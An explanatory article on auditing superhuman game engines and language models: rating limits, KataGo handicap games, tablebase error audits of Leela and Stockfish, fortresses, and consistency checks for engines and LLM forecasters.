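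The ratings also depend on whether the test gives both networks the same number of search nodes or the same amount of time. Husna and Müller's stronger network took 64.1 seconds to analyse 126 endgame positions at 100 search nodes each, about 53 times as long as the smaller one, which took 1.2 seconds. In a match by the clock, the smaller network could search many more nodes, so the rating gap should be narrower.

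### Results that no single number can express

Elo ratings assume that strength forms a single ranking, but match results can be non-transitive, running in a circle as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose A scores 60% against B, B scores 60% against C and C scores 60% against A. Each result implies a lead of 70 points, so going round the circle would put A 210 points above itself. The best fit gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every match, though one player in each pair scores 60%.

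*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposes giving each player a pair of numbers in addition to a rating. The prediction for A against B adds a cyclic term to the rating difference. This term is A's first number times B's second, minus A's second times B's first. With the pairs A = (9, 0), B = (−4.5, 7.8) and C = (−4.5, −7.8), the term is about +70 for A against B, for B against C and for C against A, so it reproduces all three results. The drawback is that the players no longer have a simple ranking.

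Non-transitive results may be less common among very strong players. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) argues that in many games, most cycles occur at middling levels of skill and few occur near perfect play. KataGo is a clear exception, because it loses most games against an adversarial policy that amateurs can defeat.

Testers can find cycles by playing every engine against every other and comparing the results with those predicted from the ratings. If the ratings predict 64% for a match and the engine scores 55% over 1,000 games, half of them draws, the difference is about eight times the standard error, so luck is unlikely to explain it. Testers can conclude little from a few games. In the TCEC forum thread, one contributor noted that Leela had scored 50% against Stockfish in the division that decides the Season 29 finalists. Reckless reached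 the final instead and scored 41% against Stockfish. This could mean that Leela does better against Stockfish than its general strength suggests, but another contributor, Uri Blass, said the division had too few games to show this. He added that Leela had lost the previous six finals to Stockfish with between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100, usually a little better than Reckless.

### Shin Jin-seo's handicap games

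A handicap makes a match between a person and a superhuman program informative by moving the expected score towards 50%. In Go, the weaker player places extra stones on the board before the first move. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

Shin had five hours per game plus a 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that it could consider about 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds.

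| Game | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | Shin resigned after 245 moves |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points |

Three games are very weak evidence of how often Shin would win. His two wins give a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 99% for his chance of winning a game. Before the match he put his chance of beating KataGo at about 10%, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026). If he meant a single game, that estimate implies less than a 3% chance of winning at least two of the three, so it was probably too low. But he said afterwards that he could not claim to beat KataGo consistently with a two-stone handicap.

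Shin's earlier record supports that caution. Park (2026) reports in *인류 최강 신진서, '2점 접바둑'으로 '최강 AI' 이길까* that he had never beaten an AI with two stones before the organisers approached him. An official of the Korean Go association told Park that other professionals could not hold out against KataGo with three stones and sometimes lost with four. Shin then spent months studying the program. In the third game he avoided large fights, which left fewer positions where KataGo could outcalculate him.

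The computer's estimate was of little use in predicting these games. Two stones put Shin about 18.5 points ahead at the start, and the AI analysis gave him a 99% chance of winning. He had the same head start in every two-stone game he had lost. The 99% figure applies to a game between two players of about the AI's strength, and a person who plays less accurately will lose such a lead much more often than once in a hundred games.

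### What a handicap says about perfect play

If two stones made the match roughly even, a perfect player could presumably give Shin at least two. Go players have an old saying that a top professional would need three stones against God. The match is consistent with this but can't confirm it, because it sets no upper limit on how much stronger than KataGo a player could be.

Handicaps measure the difference between two players, just as Elo ratings do. Shin started the third game 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5, so he lost 7 more points through mistakes than KataGo did. The final score would be the same if KataGo played perfectly and Shin lost 7 points in about 110 moves, or if KataGo lost 10 points and Shin lost 17. The 7-point difference is also uncertain, because an AI estimated his starting lead and a player who is ahead may give up points for safety.

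Perfect play is also not necessarily the hardest play for a person to face. Under the definition used here, every move in a lost position is perfect, because the best obtainable result is a loss. White begins a two-stone game in what is almost certainly a lost position, so to win it has to lead the opponent into mistakes. In the first game, KataGo opened with an unusual approach that Shin thought might have been a one-point mistake, but Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin said it made a month of preparation useless. Shin also thought that KataGo was too reluctant to take desperate risks when behind. KataGo has a setting for handicap games that makes it play as if its opponent searches less deeply, so operators can change the result without changing the network.

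Handicaps don't add up reliably either. Chosun Online reports an estimate that the 2016 AlphaGo would need three stones against today's KataGo. AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1 without a handicap, so by simple addition Lee would have needed more than three at the time, but Shin managed with two. Human players may have improved by more than a stone, and the commentator Park Jung-sang told The Korea Times that without ten years of training with AI, even three stones would have been difficult. The three-stone estimate may also be too high, people may defend a lead better than AlphaGo would, or Shin may have been lucky.

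A better test would adjust the head start during a longer match. Shin could begin with 18 points, losing two after each win and gaining two after each loss. The head start would settle around the level at which he wins half the games, and its average over the last 15 of 20 games would estimate the gap in points under those conditions. At this match's appearance fee of 50 million won a game, 20 games would cost a billion won, or about $670,000, before any bonuses for winning.

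Even that would not measure how many points each player loses compared with perfect play, because measuring this requires positions with known answers. In one set of endgames that White could win, Husna and Müller found that KataGo, using 500 search visits per move, kept the win in 90.8% of its games against an exact solver.

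## Checking engine moves against exact solutions

The correct answer is known for some positions in chess endgames, Go endgames and a few smaller games, so researchers can count the mistakes an engine makes in them.

### How a tablebase is built

The program that builds a tablebase takes one set of pieces at a time, such as king and queen against king, and works backwards from finished games:

1. List all the positions and mark every checkmate as lost for the player to move.
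2. Mark a position as won if the player to move has at least one move to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no position gets a new mark. The remaining positions are draws.

The calculation uses no estimates, so the only possible errors are bugs and mismatched rules. A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the builders need the smaller tablebases first, along with the results of every possible promotion. According to Lichess' *Op1*, a post on the free chess site, rook and three pawns against rook and pawn depends on 175 other eight-piece endgames. Allowing promotion only to a queen would reduce that number to eight, but some positions would then get the wrong result.

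A complete set of tablebases covers the approximately 4.2 × 10^14 legal positions with seven pieces in 18.4 terabytes. There are about 90 times as many positions with eight pieces, and ChessBase (2022) expected the full set to exceed 700 terabytes. Nobody has finished it, but Lichess now offers a partial set of 63 tebibytes. It covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file, so that neither can promote without a capture. Only a capture can break up such a pair, and every capture leads to a position in the seven-piece tablebases, so the builders could solve these positions without the rest of the eight-piece set.

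The partial set holds only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that occur in real games, because a game starts with eight pairs of facing pawns and often at least one pair survives. An auditor who samples from this set therefore tests only endgames with facing pawns, and the engine's error rate may be different in the other half of positions from real games.

### The audit procedure

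Haque and colleagues used tablebases to audit Leela in every nontrivial endgame with three pieces and in six endgames with four. Their procedure works for any engine:

1. List every legal position in the endgame, counting mirror images once. If there are too many, draw a random sample.
2. Discard the positions in which no mistake is possible, because every legal move leads to the same result.
3. Turn off the engine's access to tablebases, and fix its settings so that it gives the same move each time.
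4. Let the engine choose one move in each position, and repeat this with several search budgets.
5. Look up the result before and after each move. Count a mistake only if a win became a draw or a loss, or a draw became a loss.

By this definition, a move that delays checkmate from five moves to twenty is correct. That suits a test of perfect play, but an engine could keep a won position at every move, never make progress, and draw under the fifty-move rule without a recorded mistake. An auditor can catch this by also playing some positions out to the end.

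The audit can take a long time. Haque and colleagues took 30 days to run four search budgets on two million positions with king and queen against king and queen.

### Leela's mistakes in small endgames

The table shows how many mistakes Haque and colleagues found in four of the endgames. They used Leela version 0.27 with its best network as of early May 2021.

| Endgame | Positions tested | No search | 400 simulations | 800 | 1,600 |
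|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and pawn v king and pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 129 | 52 |
| King and pawn v king and rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 73 | 26 |
| King and queen v king and rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 18 | 1 |
| King and rook v king and rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Search removed most of the mistakes, but training mattered more. A network from an early stage of training made 41,763 mistakes in the pawn endgame with 400 simulations, twice as many as the fully trained network made without search.

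Leela's error rate rose steeply with one more piece. In a random sample of positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen, it made mistakes in 1.86% without search and 0.028% with 1,600 simulations. The second figure is about 60 times the average for the four-piece endgames with the same number of simulations. Extending this trend to a full board would be risky, because the five-piece figure comes from a single endgame that the researchers chose for its difficulty.

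The audit also produces mistakes for testing human or automated reviewers, and their number depends on how much the engine searches. Across all six four-piece endgames, Leela with 1,600 simulations made 89 mistakes in 20.6 million positions, so a reviewer would have to read about 230,000 moves to find one. Without search it made 47,581, which is enough for a test, but they are easier to spot. In king and queen against king and rook, 400 simulations removed every mistake in positions where the win was close. The mistakes that remain with search tend to be in positions far from the end of the game. A reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes made without search will probably catch a smaller share of those made with it.

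### From one move to a whole game

In the pawn endgame, Leela's error rate was 0.44% per position without search and 0.009% with 400 simulations. If an engine makes a mistake with probability p on each of n moves, independently, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Over 40 moves, this gives about 16% without search and 0.4% with 400 simulations. These figures show how quickly small error rates add up, but they may be poor predictions for several reasons.

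Mistakes are not independent, because a difficult position usually leads to another difficult one. If all the mistakes Leela makes without search fell in a tenth of its games, the rate in those games would be 4.4% per move, and 84% of them would contain a mistake. The other games would contain none, so about 8% of all games would contain a mistake, half the original estimate.

The test also gave every position equal weight, but real games reach some far more often than others and never reach many of them. An opponent who knew where Leela goes wrong could steer towards those positions, and the 84% would then be the better estimate. The error rate applies only to positions where a mistake was possible. Real games also include positions where every move leads to the same result, so 40 moves contain fewer than 40 chances to go wrong.

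### Stockfish and Leela compared

Sadmine, Husna and Müller ran a similar audit on Stockfish 15.1 and Leela 0.29 in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (2023). Without search, Leela made mistakes in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, compared with 1.47% and 1.67% for Stockfish. Leela did better in most of the four-piece endgames. In a 1% sample of the five-piece endgames, Stockfish had the lower error rate in 9 of 12 groups.

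This is weak evidence about which engine is more accurate. To make the engines about equally strong, the researchers set Stockfish to a rating of 2850, the highest its strength setting offered. That setting makes the engine play worse than it can, so it may have caused some of the mistakes. The condition without search also favors Leela, whose policy network proposes moves directly. Stockfish has no such network and relies on a small, fast evaluation function that it normally applies to millions of positions. The researchers repeated the test on four groups of positions with 400 nodes for each engine. Both made far fewer mistakes, and Leela still made fewer than Stockfish, but Stockfish searches 400 nodes in a tiny fraction of a second.

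Leela's results differ greatly between the two audits. With king and rook against king and rook, Haque and colleagues counted 252 mistakes without search, and Sadmine and colleagues counted 9,150 in a set of about the same size. The later audit probably used a weaker network, since the researchers aimed for a rating of 2850 for Leela too. An error rate therefore applies only to one network with one search budget, so an auditor would have to run new tests on Stockfish 19 and Leela's current networks.

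In won positions with king, queen and rook against king and pawn, Stockfish was attacking the pawn in 87% of the positions it misplayed, compared with 57.5% of those it played correctly. This pattern would be hard to guess from its rating, and human players rarely miss the chance to capture a last pawn.

### When more search gives a worse move

People who doubt an engine's move often let it search for longer, which usually helps. But in one position with king, queen and rook against king and queen, Leela chose a winning move with up to 36 simulations, moves that only draw with 37 to 80,187, and a winning move again after that. An auditor who doubted its move at 1,600 simulations and ran fifty times as many would still have got a drawing move.

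The cause is the averaging in Monte Carlo tree search. As a move gets more visits, the policy network influences it less, and the choice depends more on the average value of the positions that follow. If the value network overrates most of the positions after a drawing move, extra visits add more overrated positions to the average. The search recovers only when it reaches positions deep enough for the network to evaluate correctly.

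The number of moves to mate poorly predicts where this happens. In the longest win of the same endgame, 131 half-moves from mate, Leela preferred a winning move from the first simulation onward.

### Solved endgames in Go

Nobody can build tablebases like these for Go, because the board fills up during the game. Late in the game, however, the open areas may become separate, so a move in one doesn't affect the others. An exact solver can then work out each area separately and combine the results using the mathematics of sums of games. Husna and Müller used such a solver to test KataGo on 22 endgame problems from a book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In every problem, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so a one-point mistake loses the game.

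With 100 visits per move, KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 74% of the original problems. It found one in 98.3% of 126 easier positions taken from games the solver had played against itself, most of which offered several winning moves. In games that started from positions like these, KataGo kept the win against the solver 90.8% of the time. Haque, Husna and colleagues report this as 109 wins and 11 losses in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, and say that the solver won all 120 games when it had White. They say KataGo searched 100 visits per move, but the published paper says 500. Whichever figure is right, KataGo erred in about one position in 60 but lost about one game in 11, because winning a game takes several correct moves in a row.

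As Husna and Müller raised the search budget in steps from 100 to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate rose and then fell. In one problem, a search of more than 200,000 visits switched between three losing moves and never settled on the only winning one. It put White's chance of winning at 30–34%, when the correct figure was 100%. In another problem, KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 visits but later abandoned it for a losing one. Husna and Müller found that KataGo has trouble with long corridors of similar value, where it often chooses a simple capture over a slightly larger gain elsewhere. When the network gives winning and losing moves almost the same value, more search mostly changes their order.

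Counting only the mistakes that change the result hides some of KataGo's weaknesses. In 345 positions where one local move was clearly the most valuable, KataGo with 100 visits always kept the win but chose that move only 74% of the time. These problems are unusual by design, so the 74% can't be used to estimate how often KataGo errs in ordinary endgames.

### Small games that self-play fails to master

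Self-play can also fail on games much simpler than chess. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winning strategy is to leave the opponent heaps whose sizes, written in binary, have an even number of ones in every column. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the winning move is to take the whole heap of nine, because the remaining heaps, 001, 011, 101 and 111, have four ones in the last column and two in each of the others.

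Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-type program on Nim. It did well on small boards but got much worse as the number of heaps grew, and it could not handle ten heaps. On large boards its policy and value networks were no better than random guessing. Nim is hard for these networks because who is winning depends on whether certain numbers are odd or even, which any single counter can change. If one heap is covered, we can't infer anything about who is winning from the others. In chess, we can still make a reasonable guess with a corner of the board covered, and a network can improve from rough guesses like that.

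Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which wins from the starting position, from an expert, which finds the right move in any legal position. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) shows the difference using Connect Four and Chomp, a game in which players bite pieces off a rectangular chocolate bar and the one who takes the poisoned corner square loses. Exact solvers exist for both. On Chomp boards of 9 by 10 and 10 by 11 squares, a standard AlphaZero-type program played no perfect games in 60 attempts. After the solver's best moves were added to its training, it played all 60 games perfectly on the larger board. But it found a winning move in only 29 of 35 random positions from that board where one existed. An audit that tested only games from the starting position would have missed these errors.

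In Connect Four, the standard program matched the solver's best moves 78.5% of the time. Some of the mismatches did not change the result, because this solver ranks quick wins above slow ones. Others did, as in one recorded game where the program's first move turned a theoretical win into a loss.

Kong and colleagues describe their standard program as strong, but they trained it for only 10 to 20 rounds of 700 games and report no matches against people or established engines. Their experiment is better evidence about how self-play goes wrong than about superhuman systems. In 14% of the Connect Four positions that the solver listed as lost, the player to move went on to win, because the opponent also made mistakes. Training on these results teaches the network wrong values for those positions, which then guide the next round of games.

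### Fortresses

Tablebases cannot test positions with many pieces, but people can prove the results of a few such positions by argument. A fortress is a position in which the side with less material cannot lose because the opponent has no way to break through. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) describes one from an April 2025 game between Stockfish and Leela. Stockfish, playing White, rated its position as almost certainly won. Leela then gave up its queen to close the position. White's queen and rooks had no square from which to break through, and the game was drawn after 132 moves.

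A person can see that a fortress is a draw by checking the entry squares. Search only compares lines of play, and in a fortress every line ends with the stronger side still ahead in material. The evaluation function therefore reports a large advantage until the search is deep enough for the fifty-move rule to take effect, which can be 100 half-moves away. Stockfish follows roughly 1.5 moves per half-move, so a search that deep would have about 4 × 10^17 lines. Many of them lead to the same positions, which would reduce the work, but it would still be far beyond a normal search.

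People can also construct fortresses to expose this weakness. In 2017 the Penrose Institute published a position in which Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against four white pawns. Black's queen and rooks are shut in behind pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White can draw by keeping the king on light squares, but chess engines scored the position as overwhelmingly in Black's favor.

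Stockfish's developers have little reason to fix this. A commenter on *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, a forum post about a similar position, points out that every change to the engine must pass Fishtest and that fortresses are rare. If a fortress detector saved half a point in one game out of 5,000, it would add about 0.07 Elo points, too little for a normal test to detect. If the extra code also slowed the engine enough to lose one Elo point, the tests would favour leaving it out. The commenter does not speak for the developers, but the argument follows from how Fishtest works. The commenter also thinks that a slightly weaker version of Stockfish that recognises fortresses would not be hard to make.

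Engines can also make the opposite mistake. ChessBase describes a position from a 1998 youth championship in which Black can force mate in 370 moves. After a minute on a laptop, a strong engine with six-piece tablebases chose the only winning move but rated Black as just slightly better. An audit that checked only the moves would count this as correct, but anyone who relied on the engine's score would underestimate Black's advantage.

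### Plaskett's puzzle

A composed position can also have a forced win that normal search overlooks. In the best-known example, which Gijs van Breukelen composed in 1970, White is behind in material and wins by giving up more. The puzzle is named after the grandmaster James Plaskett, who showed it to players at a tournament in 1987, where only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it.

Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) gave the puzzle to both engines in *Chess AI*. After 77 seconds, at a depth of 30 half-moves, Stockfish 14 rated White almost three pawns behind and did not have the winning move among its top five. After 18 minutes, at depth 39, it rated the winning move at almost four pawns in White's favour. The delay occurs because Stockfish searches less deeply on moves it ranks as probably bad. It ranks sacrifices near the bottom, so the knight sacrifice that makes the win possible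 gets a shallow search until the overall depth is very large.

Leela did not find the win in 60 million nodes on a corrected version of the puzzle, mostly because it searched the wrong first move. Its policy network gave the winning move a probability of 7.4% and a tempting knight capture 15.8%, and 92.5% of the search went to the capture. When Maharaj and colleagues played the winning first move for it, Leela found the mate after 5.5 million nodes, about a hundredth of what Stockfish needed from the same position. Leela had spent about 4.4 million nodes on that move in the failed search, so it may have been close to finding the win.

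This suggests using several engines that search differently. Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2023 that a group of AlphaZero variants, trained to play differently from one another, solved twice as many hard puzzles as AlphaZero alone, including Penrose positions. Specialised programs can do better still on a narrow class of positions. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match, Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov reached an endgame in which Black had only one drawing move, a bishop retreat to the corner. According to Lichess, analysts needed about thirty years to establish this, and the first program able to settle it was FinalGen, from 2012. FinalGen handles only endgames where each side has exactly one piece besides king and pawns. The eight-piece tablebases now confirm the result.

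### Why strength and correctness come apart

In the 50,000-game test, Stockfish scored no measurably better with six-piece tablebases than without them. Even at the top of the margin of error, perfect play with six or fewer pieces would add only about half a point every 130 games. Errors in these endgames are rare at normal search budgets, many games end with more than six pieces on the board, and a mistake changes the result only if the opponent exploits it.

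A rating weights each error by how often it loses points against the opponents in the test. An audit against exact solutions counts every error once, even if the position would almost never arise. A stronger engine can therefore be less correct in some positions. For example, Stockfish misjudged the fortress in April 2025 but still won the match against Leela.

Developers who want to win games are right to follow the rating, but anyone deciding whether to rely on a system also needs the error rate, because the rating reflects only the situations that came up in testing. If the opponent or the circumstances change, rare errors can become common. A player who knew that Stockfish misjudges blocked positions could aim for one in every game, and the error would then hurt Stockfish's results far more than its rating suggests.

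## Testing for contradictions when there is no answer key

Exact solutions cover only a small part of chess and Go. In the rest, an auditor can still use consistency checks.

### What a contradiction proves

A consistency check rests on a relation P between inputs x₁, …, xₙ and a relation Q between their unknown true answers y₁, …, yₙ:

if P(x₁, …, xₙ) holds, then Q(y₁, …, yₙ) holds.

If the inputs satisfy P but the system's answers violate Q, at least one answer is wrong.

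The size of the contradiction also gives a minimum size for the error. Suppose two chess positions must have the same true value v, and an engine evaluates them at a and b, which differ by d. The distance from a to b can't exceed the distance from a to v plus the distance from v to b, so

d ≤ |a − v| + |b − v|.

If two evaluations that should be equal differ by d, their errors add up to at least d, so at least one evaluation is off by d/2 or more. For example, if Leela evaluates a position at +0.7 and its mirror image at +0.1, at least one of those numbers is wrong by 0.3 or more.

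If the two evaluations agree, d and the bound are both zero. Leela could give both positions +0.7 when the true value is −1, and the check would miss the error. It would also miss the fortress that Stockfish misjudged against Leela, because an engine that rates a drawn position as won will probably rate its mirror image as won too.

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes the same asymmetry for experts who take a test. If two experts disagree, they can't both be fully correct, but if they agree completely, any score is still possible. Corrada-Emmanuel uses this to build an alarm for AI judges that needs no answer key. For example, if two judges mark 200 answers as right or wrong and disagree on 50, exactly one is wrong on each of those 50. Together they made at least 50 errors, so one made at least 25 and scored no more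 than 87.5%. An auditor who requires 90% knows that at least one judge has failed. If they disagree on only 10 answers, the auditor learns very little, since both could be wrong about the other 190.

### Four rules for chess

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela with four rules that an amateur can verify:

- Forced moves: if a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the result, so the position should have the same value before and after.
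- Board transformations: a chess board has a fixed direction only because of pawns and castling. Without them, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the value.
- Position mirroring: if White and Black exchange their setups and the turn to move, the player to move has the same chances as before.
- Recommended moves: the value should hardly change when the engine plays the move it considers best.

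They took 400,000 middlegame positions from master games for three of the rules. The transformation rule needs positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so they generated 200,000, each with the same four pieces for both sides. They then compared Leela's evaluation across seven rotations and reflections. Leela searched 400 nodes per evaluation. The table shows how often its evaluations differed by more than a given amount on its scale from −1 to +1.

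| Rule | Positions | Above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

A gap above 0.5 means that at least one of the two evaluations is off by more than 0.25. Leela had gaps of this size in about 180 of the generated positions and about 120 of the recommended-move tests. In one position from a master-level game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move it gave Black no chance, because the move let White go for mate.

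Leela's evaluation should stay about the same after its recommended move is played, even if that move is a mistake. Leela evaluates a position by the best move it has found, so the evaluations before and after the move estimate the same thing. Small gaps are normal because each move removes a little uncertainty, and the researchers did not count them as failures.

Stockfish 15.1 also violated all four rules. With its neural network, it matched Leela's strength at about 81,000 nodes. With its old handwritten evaluation, it needed about 4.1 million nodes to play equally well, but it was more consistent. Its evaluation changed by more than 0.5 after 0.2% of its recommended moves, compared with 1.1% for the neural network version. With only 81,000 nodes, the handwritten version's figure rose to 1.2%, so its consistency came mostly from the extra search. Two engines of the same strength can therefore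 differ several-fold in how often they contradict themselves.

### More search and a directed search

Leela's consistency improved slowly with more search. When Fluri and colleagues raised the budget eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, the number of recommended-move violations fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the gap. The decline was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If it continued at the faster rate, making gaps above 0.25 a thousand times rarer would take about 1,900 times as much search.

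Random sampling becomes inefficient as violations become rare, so the researchers tried a genetic algorithm. It starts with 1,000 random boards and measures how much Leela's evaluation changes when each board is rotated by 180 degrees. It keeps the boards with the largest changes, swaps pieces between them, alters them slightly and repeats this for up to 20 generations. With 1,600 nodes per evaluation and 50,000 positions for each method, evaluation changes above 0.75 appeared in 0.01% of positions in the random search, 0.09% in the first genetic run and 0.2% in the second. The size of the increase is uncertain because 0.01% of 50,000 is only about five positions. The genetic algorithm also found fewer small evaluation changes than the random search, because it looks for the largest ones.

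A chess player objected that Leela may not be superhuman with so few nodes. On the player's computer, a similar version found the winning move in both positions of one mirrored pair after about 12,000 nodes, or a few seconds. One of the researchers replied that a 2021 version had an estimated human rating of about 3000 with 100 nodes and 3300 with 1,000, both above any human player's peak. The player then accepted that Leela was almost certainly superhuman with hundreds of nodes.

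Some published examples of contradictions depend on the search budget. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) found this problem in an earlier study of Stockfish that used metamorphic testing, which checks whether a program's outputs on related inputs are consistent. They reproduced the original violations at the original search depth of 10 half-moves, but found far fewer with deeper search and realistic positions. They concluded that the method is not yet an effective way to find faults in Stockfish.

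Deeper search can remove a contradiction without making either evaluation correct, since both may settle on the same wrong number. An auditor should run the check with the search budget the engine will use in practice. If the check finds no contradictions at great depth, the evaluations may still contain errors that it no longer detects.

### Contradictions in language models

Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two language models from 2022–23, on 380 questions about future events. They checked whether the forecasts followed four rules. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and rewording a question should not change the forecast. The predicted men's 100-metre world record can't get slower over time, and conditional probabilities have to satisfy Bayes' rule, P(A|B) P(B) = P(B|A) P(A). They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted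 scores above 0.2 as strong.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation between answers to the same question explained less than 20% of the strong violations in the rewording test. GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on the first three checks but hardly better on the most complex one, so harder checks may remain useful as models improve.

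In a legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether 1,560 suspects should get bail. It refused bail to 78 of them (5%) but would have granted it if their criminal records had been worse. We can see that these answers conflict without knowing the right decision.

Language models also contradict themselves about chess. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models from 2025 to evaluate 500 pawnless positions and the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. A pair counted as consistent if the two evaluations differed by no more than 300 centipawns, or three pawns. The best model was consistent on 10.6% of pairs and the worst on 1.6%. The models refused to evaluate 1,367 rotated positions, nearly always because they wrongly considered the position illegal. In 818 of these answers they claimed that one side had more than one king. They seem to have misread the board descriptions,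 so the test measured their reading at least as much as their judgement of chess.

The average gap between paired evaluations would have been misleading. GPT-5.1 had by far the largest average on the rotated boards, 2,531 centipawns, but it gave ordinary scores to both positions in 366 pairs. DeepSeek Chat's average of 997 is based on only 32 pairs, because it refused to answer many of the others or gave scores that mean a forced checkmate. An auditor should therefore report the share of all pairs that were consistent and count refusals separately.

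### Whether contradictions predict errors

A contradiction proves that an error exists, but checking for contradictions is more useful if the positions or questions that produce them also have more of the errors that matter. The best evidence on this comes from forecasting, where the outcomes eventually become known.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure a contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p and its opposite the probability q, the profit is

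−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The profit is zero when p and q add up to 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a profit of about 0.01, and forecasts of 89% and 1% give about 0.057, though both pairs add up to a total ten points away from 100%. The second profit is larger because a ten-point error matters more when an event is nearly certain or nearly impossible.

They then compared how much several forecasters contradicted themselves with their Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Contradictions about conditional probabilities tracked the Brier score most closely, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. For contradictions between the probabilities of an event and its opposite,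 the correlation was 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions, so on the news questions the more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

Some of this correlation may reflect general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The researchers tested only a few models. The correlations compare whole forecasters, so they don't show that a forecaster is most wrong on the questions where it contradicts itself. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in chess. When the rotated boards were left out, the six models ranked in the same order by consistency as by agreement with Stockfish, except for the first two places. But Stockfish searched only ten half-moves deep, so agreeing with it doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

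Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested whether removing contradictions improves forecasts. They trained a small language model, with a penalty for contradictions, to read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions and revise the forecasts together. On 1,587 test questions, the contradictions shrank by 82–90% and the Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. When they trained the model without the penalty, the Brier score improved by 9.7%, which is not significantly different, so the penalty made the forecasts more consistent but apparently no more accurate. Reading the reasoning mattered more, because without it the improvement was only 2.7%.

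They also give an example of why contradictions are hard to correct. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These can't both be right, and the smallest correction sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the correction moves the first forecast five points further from the truth and the second five points closer.

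The total squared error still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025. Moving a group of forecasts to the nearest consistent ones never increases their total squared distance from the true probabilities, but the gain can be small, and the forecast a user cares about may not improve. In the experiment, this correction improved the Brier score of the original questions by 2.8%. Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own forecasts has no such guarantee, and doing so removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse.

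None of these studies compared contradictions with exact results in chess. The positions that Fluri and colleagues generated have eight pieces, one too many for the complete tablebases, so a direct test would need slightly smaller positions:

1. Draw random pawnless positions with at most seven pieces, and audit the engine's moves against a tablebase in the way that Haque and colleagues did.
2. Let the engine also evaluate the seven rotations and reflections of each position with the same search budget, and save the largest gap.
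3. Compare the rate of mistakes in positions with large gaps and in the rest, and count the mistakes in positions where the gap was small.

An invented example shows how both conclusions could hold at once. Suppose the engine makes 400 mistakes in 100,000 positions, and the gap is above 0.25 in 1,000 positions, 60 of which contain a mistake. A flagged position would be about 17 times as likely to contain a mistake as an unflagged one (6% against 0.34%), so the check would be a good way to choose positions for closer study. But it would miss 340 of the 400 mistakes, so a position that passed would be only slightly less likely than average to contain a mistake.

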